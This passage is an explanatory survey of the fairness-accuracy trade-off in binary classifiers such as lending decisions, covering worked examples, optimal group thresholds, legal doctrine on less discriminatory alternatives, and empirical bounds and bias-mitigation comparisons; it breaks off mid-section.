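# The fairness–accuracy trade-off in binary classifiers: when reducing group disparity costs utility and when it does not

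## What "reducing disparity at no cost" means

The fairness–accuracy trade-off is the loss of accuracy, profit or some other benefit that an organisation may have to accept when it makes an automated decision rule treat groups of people more equally. The rules discussed here are binary classifiers, which make one of two decisions about each person, such as whether to approve a loan or invite an applicant to interview. Most use a statistical model, fitted to past cases, to turn the facts on file about a person into a score. The organisation then selects everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, called the threshold.

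Binary classifiers often select members of one group at a higher rate than members of another, or wrongly reject them at a lower rate. Many researchers have assumed that narrowing such a gap reduces utility. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) treats a frequent tension between fairness and performance as well known. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) calls the belief in an inevitable trade-off "descriptively inaccurate". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "no cost" can refer to several different claims.

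### A worked example

Take a lender with 20 applicants, ten from group A and ten from group B. Each applicant has a score from 0 to 100, and the lender approves everyone at 50 or above. The table sorts the applicants by the lender's decision and by what would happen to the loan. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. The example assumes that knowledge, and also that the outcomes themselves are free of bias.)

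| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive) | 5 | 2 |
| Approved, would default (false positive) | 1 | 1 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative) | 1 | 2 |
| Refused, would default (true negative) | 3 | 5 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, which here means the share who would repay. It is 60% in A and 40% in B. The lender approves 60% of A and 30% of B, so the selection-rate disparity is 30 percentage points. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of people who would repay whom the lender approves. It is five out of six in A (83%) and two out of four in B (50%), a disparity of 33 points. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, 25% in A and 17% in B. The lender decides correctly for eight people in A and seven in B, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

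Disparities can also be expressed as ratios. For example, B's selection rate is half of A's. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies the "four-fifths" guideline from US employment practice to a hiring algorithm. Under this guideline, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant.

On the other side of the ledger is utility, meaning whatever the decision-maker wants from the classifier. Accuracy is the usual stand-in, but it gives a bad loan and a missed good loan the same weight, and few lenders would. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, use a more flexible measure:

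$$U = \text{TPR} - \lambda \cdot \text{FPR}$$

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates over all applicants, and λ is the weight given to false positives. Because ten of the 20 applicants would repay and ten would default, λ here equals the loss on a default divided by the gain on a repaid loan. With a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, the classifier scores 0.6 for a lender with λ = 0.5 and 0.3 for a lender with λ = 2. A programme with a fixed number of places, k, might instead use precision at k, the share of true positives among the k highest-ranked people. Seven of the nine people approved here would repay, so precision at 9 is 78%.

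Suppose two of the refused applicants in group B score just below the cut-off. One scores 48 and would default; the other scores 46 and would repay. The lender could lower B's cut-off to 47, which would approve only the first, or to 45, which would approve both. It could also train a different model that reverses the order of these two and leaves everything else unchanged, so that only the one who would repay is approved.

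| | Original | B's cut-off at 47 | B's cut-off at 45 | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra approvals in B | none | one who would default | both | one who would repay |
| Selection rates, A and B | 60%, 30% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 50% | 60%, 40% |
| Selection-rate disparity | 30 points | 20 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Recall, A and B | 83%, 50% | 83%, 50% | 83%, 75% | 83%, 75% |
| Recall disparity | 33 points | 33 points | 8 points | 8 points |
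| False positive rates, A and B | 25%, 17% | 25%, 33% | 25%, 33% | 25%, 17% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| U with λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| U with λ = 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

At the cut-off of 47, a single decision has changed. It lowers selection-rate disparity by ten points and accuracy by five, which is an ordinary trade-off. If the lender measures recall disparity instead, it has lost the same accuracy without reducing disparity. For a decision-maker who cares only about reaching as many good borrowers as possible (λ = 0), the selection gap has narrowed with no loss of utility, since overall recall is still 70%.

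Whether the cut-off of 45 reduces disparity without losing utility depends on how each is measured. Both disparities fall and accuracy stays at 75%, so no utility is lost if utility means accuracy. The lender with λ = 0.5 gains utility, but the lender with λ = 2 loses a third of its utility from the same decisions. For anyone who measures fairness by false positive rates, the gap is still eight points, but in the opposite direction.

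A cruder way to narrow the gap is for the lender to refuse one of the five good borrowers it now approves in group A. Selection-rate disparity would fall to 20 points and recall disparity to 17, but accuracy would drop to 70% and group B would get no more loans. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group, or for everyone, without helping the worse-off group.

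Separate cut-offs of this kind, called group-specific thresholds, are theoretically convenient but often unavailable. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the US statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on job-related tests. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that US credit law is commonly read to forbid separate predictive models for different groups.

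### Three separate questions

Once one disparity measure and one utility measure are chosen, each available classifier can be plotted as a point on a chart with disparity on one axis and utility on the other. The frontier is the set of classifiers that cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other. Of the four classifiers in the table, the cut-off of 45 and the different model are on the frontier when judged by accuracy and selection-rate disparity. If recall disparity is used instead, only the different model is. Wilms and Heitz prove, for a wide range of fairness measures, that the frontier's position depends on the population, the utilities and the fairness measure, not on the technical method used to build the classifier. Their frontier covers every conceivable decision rule, including rules that use group membership, so an organisation limited to simple models or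 one common threshold may have a worse set of options.

One question about the frontier itself is whether the best possible classifier loses utility when its disparity is capped. The best possible classifier here is the Bayes-optimal one, the most accurate that the available features allow given full knowledge of the population. If the lender in the example could foresee every outcome, it would approve six people in A and four in B and make no mistakes. Its selection rates would still differ by 20 points, entirely because the base rates differ. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to misclassify two people deliberately, which would lower accuracy to 90%. Requiring equal recall would not reduce accuracy, because recall is already 100% in both groups.

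Whether the organisation can replace its current model with one that is both more accurate and less disparate depends on how far that model is from the frontier. A model can be far from the frontier even when reducing disparity along the frontier requires a large loss of accuracy. The lender's original classifier, with 75% accuracy and a disparity of 30 points before any attempt to reduce it, is well short of the frontier. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines a better alternative as one that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, with a strict improvement in at least one of these respects. No such alternative exists exactly when the current algorithm lies on the frontier. Because neither group may lose accuracy, this definition excludes the levelling-down move above, which cuts accuracy in group A from 80% to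 70%.

The main reason to expect that replacements exist is model multiplicity, which means that many models can have about the same accuracy and still decide differently about individuals and groups. Black and colleagues give the example of ten people and a minimum error rate of 10%. Ten different models can reach that rate, each wrong about a different person. In the lender's case, five mistakes can fall on 20 people in 15,504 ways, all with 75% accuracy, and the selection-rate disparity ranges from 70 points in A's favour to 30 points in B's. A real model can't produce most of those combinations, because it can't distinguish between people who look the same in the data. But ordinary training does produce some of this variation. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point to random seeds, the choice of training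 cases and the order in which the training procedure processes them. Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy "almost always" exists, because a developer who never looked for the least disparate model is very unlikely to have found it by chance. They also acknowledge that with unlimited training data only one optimal model would remain. Their argument that a better model exists is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how large the improvement is or whether a developer could recognise it.

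An improvement measured in one sample may not hold in the population. In the example, a single applicant moves a group's selection rate by ten percentage points, so another 20 applicants could easily reverse the ranking of the four classifiers. Larger samples reduce this noise but don't eliminate it. A developer who trains a hundred models and keeps the one with the smallest measured disparity has selected partly for luck, and should expect a larger disparity in new data. This effect is called the winner's curse. A free lunch seen in only one sample is therefore only an apparent one. Fallah and colleagues show that when a developer uses limited data to aim for a particular point on the frontier, the fitted model will generally miss it, and that the miss can raise one group's errors while lowering the other's.

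The standard safeguard is held-out data, meaning data that the developer has used neither to train a model nor to choose between models. A test set used to help choose among a hundred models is no longer held out. Laufer and colleagues show that good measurements can mean little without this safeguard. Their example is a rule that approves exactly those people in a lender's old records who repaid, and everyone in the new records. If no two applicants are identical, the rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and zero disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues also observe that a court comparing two models has no held-out data, and they propose that it ask whether the alternative is "reasonably projected" to be as accurate and significantly less disparate.

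Whether disparity can be reduced at no cost matters in US courts because disparate impact law allows people to challenge a neutral-looking practice for its unequal effects, without proving intent. As Laufer and colleagues describe the procedure, the claimant first shows a disparity, for example in loan approvals. The firm can answer with business necessity: its model predicts default, and it needs to predict default. The claimant can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with less disparate impact. An alternative that reduces disparity at no cost therefore defeats the defence that the disparity was necessary. The doctrine has covered employment, housing and credit, though the federal consumer finance regulator dropped it for credit in a rule reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under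 Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). It is unsettled how much an alternative may cost the firm. Hays and colleagues find that courts do not expect firms to bear significant costs, but also that a firm can't dismiss an alternative merely because it costs something. The housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 it wrote that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. It is also unsettled who must look for an alternative. The burden traditionally falls on the claimant, but Black and colleagues want to move part of it to the firm, which has the data and is already comparing models.

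## What theory says the best possible classifier must give up

The lender in the earlier example could foresee every outcome, and would have had to misclassify two people on purpose to equalise its selection rates. A real lender knows at most the probability that each applicant will repay, which is the share of people with the same facts on file who do. Theorists studying the frontier usually assume that the lender has the correct probability for everyone, then work out how much accuracy it loses under a cap on disparity. Their results are a best case, and a lender that estimates the probabilities from a limited sample will fall short of them.

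### Why the most accurate classifier cuts at one half

Suppose an applicant will repay a loan with probability p. Approving the applicant is the correct decision with probability p, and refusing is correct with probability 1 − p. Approving instead of refusing therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Accuracy is an average over applicants, and no decision affects any other, so the most accurate classifier approves applicants whose p is above one half and refuses those whose p is below it.

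A lender that wants to maximize something other than accuracy uses a different threshold. If a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, the best threshold is c. If the lender's utility is TPR − λ·FPR and good and bad borrowers are equally common, the best threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is one third when λ = 0.5 and two thirds when λ = 2.

### Why a disparity limit gives each group its own threshold

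Suppose the lender approves a larger share of group A than of group B and has to narrow the gap. Each extra approval widens the gap if the applicant is in A and narrows it if the applicant is in B. The lender can account for this by maximising accuracy minus t times the gap, where t is the weight given to the gap.

Let π_A and π_B be the two groups' shares of all n applicants. Approving one more person changes accuracy by (2p − 1)/n. It also raises the gap by 1/(nπ_A) if the person is in A, or lowers it by 1/(nπ_B) if the person is in B. The approval is worth making when the change in accuracy exceeds the price of the change in the gap, which works out as:

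$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2\pi_A} \text{ in group A}, \qquad p > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2\pi_B} \text{ in group B}$$

The lender applies the same threshold to everyone in a group. The two groups' thresholds move in opposite directions, and the smaller group's moves further because each decision has more effect on that group's selection rate. Raising the penalty t narrows the gap in selection rates, so the lender raises it until the gap meets the limit.

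No other rule with an equally small gap can be more accurate. Such a rule would score higher on accuracy minus t times the gap, which the two thresholds already maximize. The only complication is that when many applicants share the same probability, the lender may have to approve some of them at random to meet the limit exactly.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived this form of rule for partial as well as complete reductions in disparity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, reached it through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about designing the most powerful statistical test at a given rate of false alarms. (Their corollary for selection rates drops a factor of two that their general theorem includes. The formula above has it.)

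Their framework also covers other disparity measures. For recall, the price of an approval depends on the applicant, since approving someone who is certain to default doesn't change recall at all. The condition for a member of A becomes 2p − 1 > tp/π_A+, where π_A+ is the share of all applicants who are in A and would repay. Rearranged, this is still a single threshold for the whole group:

$$p > \frac{\pi_{A+}}{2\pi_{A+} - t} \text{ in group A}, \qquad p > \frac{\pi_{B+}}{2\pi_{B+} + t} \text{ in group B}$$

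Requiring equal false positive rates gives a similar pair of thresholds. Equalised odds, which requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates, needs two Lagrange multipliers but still gives one threshold per group. Zeng and colleagues also extend the selection-rate result to more than two groups.

### How much accuracy the thresholds cost

Suppose a lender has a very large number of applicants, half from A and half from B. Their probabilities of repayment are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in A and between 0 and 0.8 in B, so the base rates are 60% and 40%, as in the earlier example.

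With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B, a gap of 25 percentage points. Its accuracy is 71.25%, the highest possible with these probabilities. To close the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy, it raises A's threshold to 0.6 and lowers B's to 0.4, which means it approves 50% of each group.

| Limit on disparity | Thresholds, A and B | Selection rates, A and B | Recall, A and B | Accuracy |
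|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 78.1%, 60.9% | 71.25% |
| Selection gap halved | 0.55, 0.45 | 56.25%, 43.75% | 72.7%, 68.4% | 70.94% |
| Selection gap closed | 0.60, 0.40 | 50%, 50% | 66.7%, 75.0% | 70.00% |
| Recall gap closed | 0.562, 0.429 | 54.7%, 46.4% | 71.3%, 71.3% | 70.69% |

Halving the selection gap lowers accuracy by 0.31 points and closing it lowers accuracy by 1.25, so the second half of the reduction reduces accuracy three times as much as the first. Closing the gap also reverses the recall gap, leaving recall higher in B than in A. A lender that wants only equal recall can stop earlier and lose 0.56 points of accuracy.

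The cost follows a simple rule. Let f be the density of scores around the threshold, meaning the share of a group's members per unit of probability. Here f is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so moving a threshold by 0.01 changes the decision for 1.25% of the group. Now raise A's threshold by s and lower B's by s:

- Each selection rate changes by fs, so the gap shrinks by d = 2fs.
- A changed decision costs nothing for someone at exactly 0.5 and 2s for someone at the new threshold. The average cost is s.
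- The decisions change for a share fs of the applicants, so the total loss is fs × s = fs².

Substituting s = d/(2f) gives:

$$\text{loss of accuracy} \approx \frac{d^2}{4f}$$

Here d is the reduction in the gap, written as a fraction. For the full 25 points, the rule gives 0.0625/5 = 0.0125, which matches the table. The rule is exact when scores are evenly spread and approximate otherwise, because f may vary between the old and new thresholds.

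The loss in accuracy grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so the first percentage point off the gap lowers the lender's accuracy by 0.002 points and the last lowers it by 0.098. The early losses are small because the first decisions to change are for applicants about whom the lender was almost indifferent. Zeng and colleagues prove more generally that, for every disparity measure of this type, the marginal loss in accuracy rises or stays the same as disparity gets smaller.

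By the same arithmetic, with f at 1.25 throughout, closing a 10-point gap completely lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, and closing a 50-point gap lowers it by 5 points. A lender that has a large gap but can accept only a small loss of accuracy could still halve the gap, losing a quarter as much accuracy as closing it completely would.

The density f matters because it measures how many cases are borderline. If the density around the threshold were 0.5 instead of 1.25, the lender would have to move its thresholds to 0.75 and 0.25 to close a 25-point gap, and would lose 3.1 points of accuracy. A lender that can foresee every outcome has no borderline cases, so every decision it changes becomes a mistake. With equal-sized groups, it loses half a point of accuracy for every point it takes off the gap. Closing its 20-point gap lowers its accuracy from 100% to 90%, while the lender with only probabilities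 goes from 71.25% to 70%. Better prediction can therefore increase the accuracy lost by equalizing selection rates, even as it makes the final decisions more accurate.

The loss also depends on group sizes. With unequal groups, it is d² divided by f(1/π_A + 1/π_B). If B made up only a tenth of the applicants, the way to close the same 25-point gap with the least loss would be to raise A's threshold slightly, to 0.52, and lower B's to 0.32. The loss would be 0.45 points instead of 1.25, because most of the adjustment would fall on a small group.

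In the equal-sized example, half of the reduction in the gap comes from refusing people in A whom the lender would otherwise have approved, so the rule partly levels down. To avoid this, the lender has to lower B's threshold to 0.3 and leave A's unchanged. That closes the gap but loses 2.5 points, twice the minimum loss. Applicants or a court may therefore prefer a different rule from the one that loses the lender the least.

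Menon and Williamson give a more general form of the cost: the sum, over everyone whose decision changes, of the distance between that person's probability of a positive outcome and the ordinary threshold. (Their error measure counts each mistake as half, so the loss of accuracy is twice this sum.) The number of decisions that must change depends on how closely the outcome lines up with group membership. In their illustration, applicants are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Everyone to the right of 0 has a positive outcome, and everyone to the right of a point t belongs to one group. When t is 0, the outcome and the group coincide, and any reduction in disparity lowers accuracy. As t moves away from 0, they overlap less, and the lender can meet stricter limits on disparity without losing accuracy. Outcomes here are certain, and the trade-off is a straight line. It becomes a curve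 when the probability of a positive outcome rises gradually from left to right.

If a lender's current model is off the frontier because it is 1.25 points less accurate than it could be, the lender can close the gap in the example without losing accuracy. To do so, it must both improve the model and adjust the thresholds.

### When the classifier may not use group membership

To apply two thresholds, the lender must know each applicant's group and act on it, which US law often forbids. The lender may still be able to use group membership while building the model, even if the finished model has to ignore it. Menon and Williamson derive the best rule for this case, as do Zeng and colleagues.

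The price argument works as before, except that the lender now has only a probability q that an applicant with these features belongs to A. For two groups of equal size, the rule is to approve when:

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + t(2q - 1)$$

The threshold depends on what an applicant's features indicate about group membership. It is near ½ + t if they strongly indicate A, near ½ − t if they strongly indicate B, and ½ if they give no information about group. If the features reveal group membership perfectly, the rule reverts to one threshold for each group.

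The utility lost to this restriction depends on how well the features indicate which group a borderline applicant belongs to. Suppose the model in the example uses only the repayment probability. Probabilities above 0.8 occur only in A and those below 0.2 only in B, so these identify the group. Between 0.2 and 0.8 the two groups are equally common, so the lender can't tell them apart and can no longer use the borderline cases around 0.5 to narrow the gap.

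The best remaining option equalises selection rates in a strange way. The lender refuses applicants with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 but still approves those between 0.5 and 0.8. It also approves applicants between 0.1 and 0.2 but still refuses those between 0.2 and 0.5. The table compares this option with group thresholds and with a lender that can only move a single cut-off for everyone.

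| What the lender may do | Accuracy with a 25-point gap | With a 12.5-point gap | With no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold for each group | 71.25% | 70.94% | 70.00% |
| Use any rule based on the probability alone | 71.25% | 67.19% | 62.50% |
| Move one common cut-off | 71.25% | 55.63% | 50.00% |

With a single cut-off, the lender can close the gap here only by approving everyone or no one. Any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 leaves the gap at exactly 25 points.

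The squared-gap rule also fails when the model's only input is the probability. Reducing the gap by the first percentage point then lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, about 150 times as much as with group thresholds. Small reductions lower accuracy only slightly if the lender can identify borderline applicants in each group and treat them differently. Real data usually lie between these extremes, since an address or a work history carries some information about group. But using such features to shift thresholds is close to using group membership by proxy, and it may not be legal even if it works.

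Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, built a tool for measuring how much accuracy is lost to fairness limits on actual datasets. They train a generator to imitate the data, draw a dense sample from it and divide the feature space into cells. Within each cell they count outcomes and group members. This reduces the population to a finite list of types, for which an optimiser can find the most accurate rule under a chosen set of fairness limits. They compare four situations, which differ in whether the classifier may use group membership and whether its features must be uncorrelated with group membership.

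Across three public datasets, they report that the best fair classifier typically keeps its accuracy, even after they remove the correlation between features and group. They also find that requiring similar people to be treated similarly stops the classifier from penalising arbitrary individuals to meet a group-level limit, which is the kind of thing the probability-only lender does. These findings depend on how well the generator imitates each dataset, because its output is treated as the population.

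### What would be possible if the lender knew the outcomes

Laufer and colleagues consider every possible way of approving and refusing a fixed set of people, including ways that no model could find. When they plot the utility and disparity of each, the points fill a polygon. Its highest point is the perfect classifier, which has a utility of 1 and a disparity equal to the difference in base rates.

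Starting from the perfect classifier, only two kinds of mistake reduce the disparity. Let group 1 be the one with the higher base rate. The lender can refuse a good borrower in group 1, which lowers utility by 1/n₊ and the gap by 1/n₁. Or it can approve a would-be defaulter in group 2, which lowers utility by λ/n₋ and the gap by 1/n₂. Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with positive and negative outcomes. The price of a unit of disparity is n₁/n₊ for the first kind of mistake and λn₂/n₋ for the second. There are always enough people to close the gap with the cheaper kind alone, so the highest utility at zero disparity is:

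$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2)$$

BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. If the current classifier's utility is at or below U*, then some set of decisions with zero disparity is at least as good. If its utility is above U*, no such set exists. (The theorem assumes that the lender can randomise, which avoids rounding problems in small populations.)

For classifiers above U*, the theorem also includes a formula for the smallest disparity available without losing utility, but the printed version is wrong. For a perfect starting classifier it gives a disparity of 1, whatever the base rates. The proof in the appendix implies this instead:

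$$\Delta_{\min} = (BR_1 - BR_2) - \frac{1 - U(h_0)}{\min\left[n_1/n_+,\ \lambda n_2/n_-\right]}$$

U(h₀) is the current classifier's utility. For the 20-applicant lender with λ = 1, a classifier that makes one mistake has a utility of 0.9, so the formula gives a minimum disparity of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Counting gives the same answer, since one deliberate mistake reduces the gap from 20 points to 10.

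In the large example, with λ = 1, U* is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%. The lender's classifier has a utility of only 0.425, so by the theorem, some decisions with no disparity give the lender at least as much utility, and in fact much more. Yet the threshold analysis showed that closing the gap must lower this lender's accuracy by 1.25 points.

Both results are correct because they make different assumptions about what the lender knows. The decisions that achieve U* require the lender to know who will repay. No classifier can distinguish between two applicants with identical features and a 60% chance of repaying, but a rule that uses the outcomes can approve the one who repays and refuse the one who defaults. With the features alone, the highest utility at zero disparity is 0.40, just below the lender's current 0.425.

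Laufer and colleagues use the theorem to answer a legal defence that a firm might raise, that because base rates differ, a gap is mathematically unavoidable for any classifier as useful as its own. Under the theorem, that argument fails unless the firm's classifier is already extremely accurate, and few are. They acknowledge that a reasonable model can't reach every point in the polygon. A firm could still defend itself by showing that no rule based on the available features does better, and U* is irrelevant to that defence. For the same reason, a claimant can't use U* as evidence that a usable alternative exists.

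### How hard it is to find the least disparate classifier

Even a firm with full information may struggle to find the best alternative. Laufer and colleagues consider a population with a finite number of types, where everyone of the same type has the same features and must receive the same decision. They prove that deciding whether a less disparate classifier of equal utility exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

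The proof uses the subset sum problem, in which the task is to find numbers in a list of positive and negative integers that add up to zero. It turns any such list into a population of applicants. A 7 on the list becomes 14 identical people in group 1, and a −4 becomes 8 identical people in group 2. All of them would repay. The current classifier approves only one person, an extra member of group 1 who would also repay. A large block of people who would default makes the groups equal in size, and approving that block would reduce utility too much.

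The current disparity is therefore one person. Since every other usable type contains an even number of people, a classifier can reduce the disparity only by approving equal numbers from each group. That requires finding numbers on the list that add up to zero, so any fast method for finding less disparate classifiers would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The search is difficult because the lender must approve or reject everyone of a given type together. Menon and Williamson show that if the lender may instead approve a fraction of a type at random, the search becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Where probabilities vary smoothly from person to person, the group thresholds already give the answer.

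The lender can also compute a close approximation without lotteries. It rounds each type's contribution to the gap, then goes through the types one by one, recording the highest utility available at each rounded total. With fine enough rounding, it gets within any chosen tolerance of the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues state their guarantee as a ratio and omit the proof. That guarantee can't hold in general, because when the smallest possible gap is zero, coming within any factor of it means finding a classifier with a gap of exactly zero, which is the original hard problem. A fixed tolerance, such as a tenth of a percentage point, avoids this difficulty and is what their legal argument requires.

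In that argument, a court would ignore alternatives that improve on the firm's model by less than some minimum amount. A firm that had searched to within that amount would be safe, and a claimant who found a larger improvement would have shown that the firm's search was inadequate. The paper also reports tests of exact and approximate methods on 250 small simulated problems with four or five types each. The exact method's longest running times grew very quickly as the inputs became more precise, while the approximate methods stayed fast and usually found an alternative when there was one.

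So computational difficulty is a weak excuse for a firm that knows its population. But, as the paper notes, the result doesn't show that a firm can find a near-optimal model from a sample of past cases, which is all any actual firm has.

### Bounds and estimates for particular populations

To use any of these results on real data, someone has to estimate how well the features predict the outcome in each group. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, give an upper limit on accuracy for any classifier that satisfies equalised odds. (They note that Dutta and colleagues have constructed distributions with no trade-off at all, but that trade-offs do appear in real datasets.)

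Their limit depends on how far apart the features of positive and negative cases are within a group. They measure this by the total variation distance, which equals the largest difference between recall and false positive rate that any classifier could achieve in that group. Under exact equalised odds, both groups have the same recall and the same false positive rate, so the difference between the two rates can't exceed what is possible in the group that is harder to predict. If α is the overall base rate and D is the distance in the harder group, then:

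$$\text{accuracy} \le \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \min(\alpha, 1-\alpha) \cdot D$$

When the rule allows a small difference ε between the groups, each group has one such limit. Each limit uses that group's distance and adds ε times the other group's share of the population. The lower limit applies.

In the large lending example, D is 0.417 in both groups and the limit is 70.83%. The best actual rule has thresholds of 0.567 and 0.433 and an accuracy of 70.69%. The limit is 0.14 percentage points too high because it assumes each group's ideal threshold, and those thresholds would give the groups different recall. It is still close enough to confirm that equalised odds reduces this lender's accuracy about half as much as equal selection rates do.

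Zhong and Tandon estimated the limits for three public datasets, grouping people by race: COMPAS, which records whether US criminal defendants reoffended within two years; a law school dataset on who passed the bar exam; and Adult, a census dataset on who earns more than $50,000.

| Estimated limit on accuracy | COMPAS | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 80.1% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
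| Equalised odds to within 5 points | 72.3% | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Exact equalised odds | 69.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |

On this evidence, equalised odds would reduce accuracy by more than ten points on COMPAS and by fairly little on Adult. The sizes of these losses are doubtful, though, because each is the difference between two upper limits, and the best real classifier may be well below both.

The estimation method also tends to understate the distances. It trains a small neural network to tell positive cases from negative ones, and a better network might separate them further. The true limits could therefore be higher than the reported ones, so the reported values aren't guaranteed limits.

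The COMPAS estimates don't fit together well either. The distance for the whole population is 0.55, but within the two groups it is only 0.31 and 0.34. That is possible only if the groups' reoffending rates differ by at least 35 percentage points, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the network underestimated the separation within the groups, where it had less training data, or overestimated it in the whole population. Either error would exaggerate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The three fairness-trained classifiers tested stayed below the limits, but that is weak evidence, because an ordinary classifier can fall short of them for many other reasons.

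*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that estimates the frontier itself rather than an upper bound on it. The method needs only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability of a positive outcome rather than a recorded yes or no. It uses no features and trains no classifier. It splits the data in two and uses one part to estimate group sizes and base rates, which determine the group thresholds for any given penalty on disparity. It uses the other part to estimate the error rate and disparity those thresholds produce. Searching over penalties then traces out the frontier, with disparity measured in either selection rates or recall.

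With accurate soft labels, the estimates provably converge on the true values as the sample grows. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, and larger threshold shifts need more data than small ones. The proof covers one trade-off weight at a time. It doesn't yet cover the whole curve the search produces, because the search uses the data to choose each new weight.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method in three settings and compared it with four existing algorithms that produce trade-off curves:

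- **Synthetic data.** They drew people from known distributions, so they could calculate the correct soft labels.
- **CIFAR-10H.** In this set of images, about 50 people labelled each picture, and the soft label is the share who chose a given answer. The "groups" are categories of picture, such as animals and artefacts.
- **Adult.** Nobody knows the true probabilities here, so they used the predictions of a logistic regression model.

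Averaged over five runs, the estimated frontier had a lower error than the competing algorithms at the same disparity, and it varied least between runs. The exception was an algorithm called MIFPO, whose curve for selection rates was lower still in almost all cases. The paper attributes this to MIFPO's design, since it optimises a different lower bound that may be below what any classifier can achieve. Several competing algorithms fell short of the best possible accuracy even without a fairness limit. A comparison of such algorithms can therefore confuse accuracy lost to the fairness limit with accuracy lost to poor optimisation.

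The synthetic test is the most convincing because its soft labels are correct by construction. On Adult, errors in the logistic regression carry over into the estimate. If the model assigns a 90% probability to people whose true probability is 80%, the method estimates that the best classifier is 90% accurate on them. An overconfident model also places too few people near the threshold, so under the squared-gap rule, reducing disparity appears to sacrifice more accuracy than it does. Before relying on an estimated frontier, a lender would need to check, separately in each group, that about 60% of applicants given a 60% probability of repaying do repay.

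## Comparisons of bias-mitigation methods on public datasets

A lender that knew every applicant's true probability of repaying would only need to set its thresholds. Developers have only past cases to learn from, and researchers have proposed many ways to reduce disparities. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on the subject in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*. Most comparisons of these methods use public datasets, so anyone can rerun the experiments.

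### Where a method can intervene

Pre-processing changes the data before training. Reweighting, for example, gives each past case a weight that depends on its group and its outcome. In the 20-applicant example, six people in group A and four in group B would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, there would be five in each. Reweighting therefore gives each repayer a weight of 5/6 in A and 5/4 in B, and each defaulter a weight of 5/4 in A and 5/6 in B. The weighted base rate is then 50% in both groups, so a model trained on the weighted data is less likely to favour A.

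In-processing methods change how a model is trained. One widely used method, exponentiated gradient, trains an ordinary model, measures its disparity, raises the penalty for selecting people from the over-selected group, and trains again. After many rounds, it has a collection of models and picks one at random for each decision. In effect, it finds the penalty t in the threshold rule by trial and error.

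Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. Group-specific thresholds are the best possible decision rule when the model's scores are correct probabilities.

Practical constraints often determine which method to use. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) point out in *ABCFair* that a company can't pre-process a model's training data if it has no access to that data. Group-specific thresholds are subject to the legal limits described earlier.

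### Thresholds against the other methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used six datasets to test many researchers' assumption that thresholds were a crude baseline that more sophisticated methods would beat. Five of the datasets come from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and contain between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each, with tasks that include predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The sixth is a survey of medical spending with about 49,000 people.

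Cruz and Hardt used four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They paired these with five fairness methods, two that alter the data and three that alter the training. Including the four plain models, this gave 20 algorithms. They trained each one 50 times with different settings, producing 1,000 models per dataset and 11,000 across 11 test scenarios. The groups were racial, and the main experiments used four of them. They measured disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in either recall or false positive rate.

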